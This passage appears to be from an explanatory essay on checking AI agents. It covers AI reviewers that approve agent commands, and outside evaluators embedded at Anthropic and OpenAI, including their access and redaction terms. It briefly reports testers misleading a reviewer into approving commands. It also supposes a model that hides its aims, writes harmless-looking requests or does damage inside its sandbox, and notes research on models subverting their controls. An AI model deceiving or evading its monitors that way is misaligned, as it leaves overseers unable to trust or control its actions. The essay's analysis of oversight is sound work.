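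The same company usually makes the agent and the reviewer, often from closely related models. If both misread "sort out the bank fees" in the same way, the reviewer won't catch the mistake. The company may also want fewer interruptions, and it controls both the agent and the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

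The first argument seems stronger for ordinary mistakes and hostile text, because the tests measured those directly. There is little evidence either way about flaws that the two models share. A reviewer from another developer would make shared flaws less likely, as would a fixed rule, such as a nightly limit that the accounting software enforces whatever either model concludes.

Someone also has to approve the reviewer's authority. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, many users got a new approver without actively choosing it, though Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. In Codex, a company's administrators can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and their version overrides the user's.

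Users keep final control mainly because they can leave these modes. Claude Code's reviewer blocks some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even when the user asks for them. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may block it again.

Even if the finance director chooses an AI reviewer and sets its limits, a later update could change how it judges. Its authority can then outlast the evidence for it, just as the agent's can. She could rerun a set of planted corrections after each update, ideally one that neither the vendor nor the agent has seen.

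### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies face the director's problem on a larger scale. A company that wants to release a stronger model, or give its models more of its research to do, usually gathers the safety evidence and makes the decision itself. In autumn 2026, two AI companies began letting outsiders gather more of that evidence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions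 in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms improve on earlier ones. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not use that right or redact anything.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Writing a criterion in advance is evidently not enough if people can disagree about whether a model has met it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that AI companies do not yet make structured safety claims that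 an outsider could cleanly verify or refute.

OpenAI followed a month after Anthropic with four groups, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

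OpenAI's terms seem tighter, judging by Apollo's account of them, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

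In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that the evaluators have narrow scopes and cannot read OpenAI's internal messages. She said that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

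In both programmes the company chooses its evaluators and sets the terms of their access. The Gujarat experiment took the choice of auditor away from the factories, so its results may not apply to these programmes. The evaluators only supply evidence, and the company still decides what its models may do.

Their evidence may not reach anyone else, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A British House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

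The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's reason seems weaker against that request, because other developers would see the copy only if it leaked.
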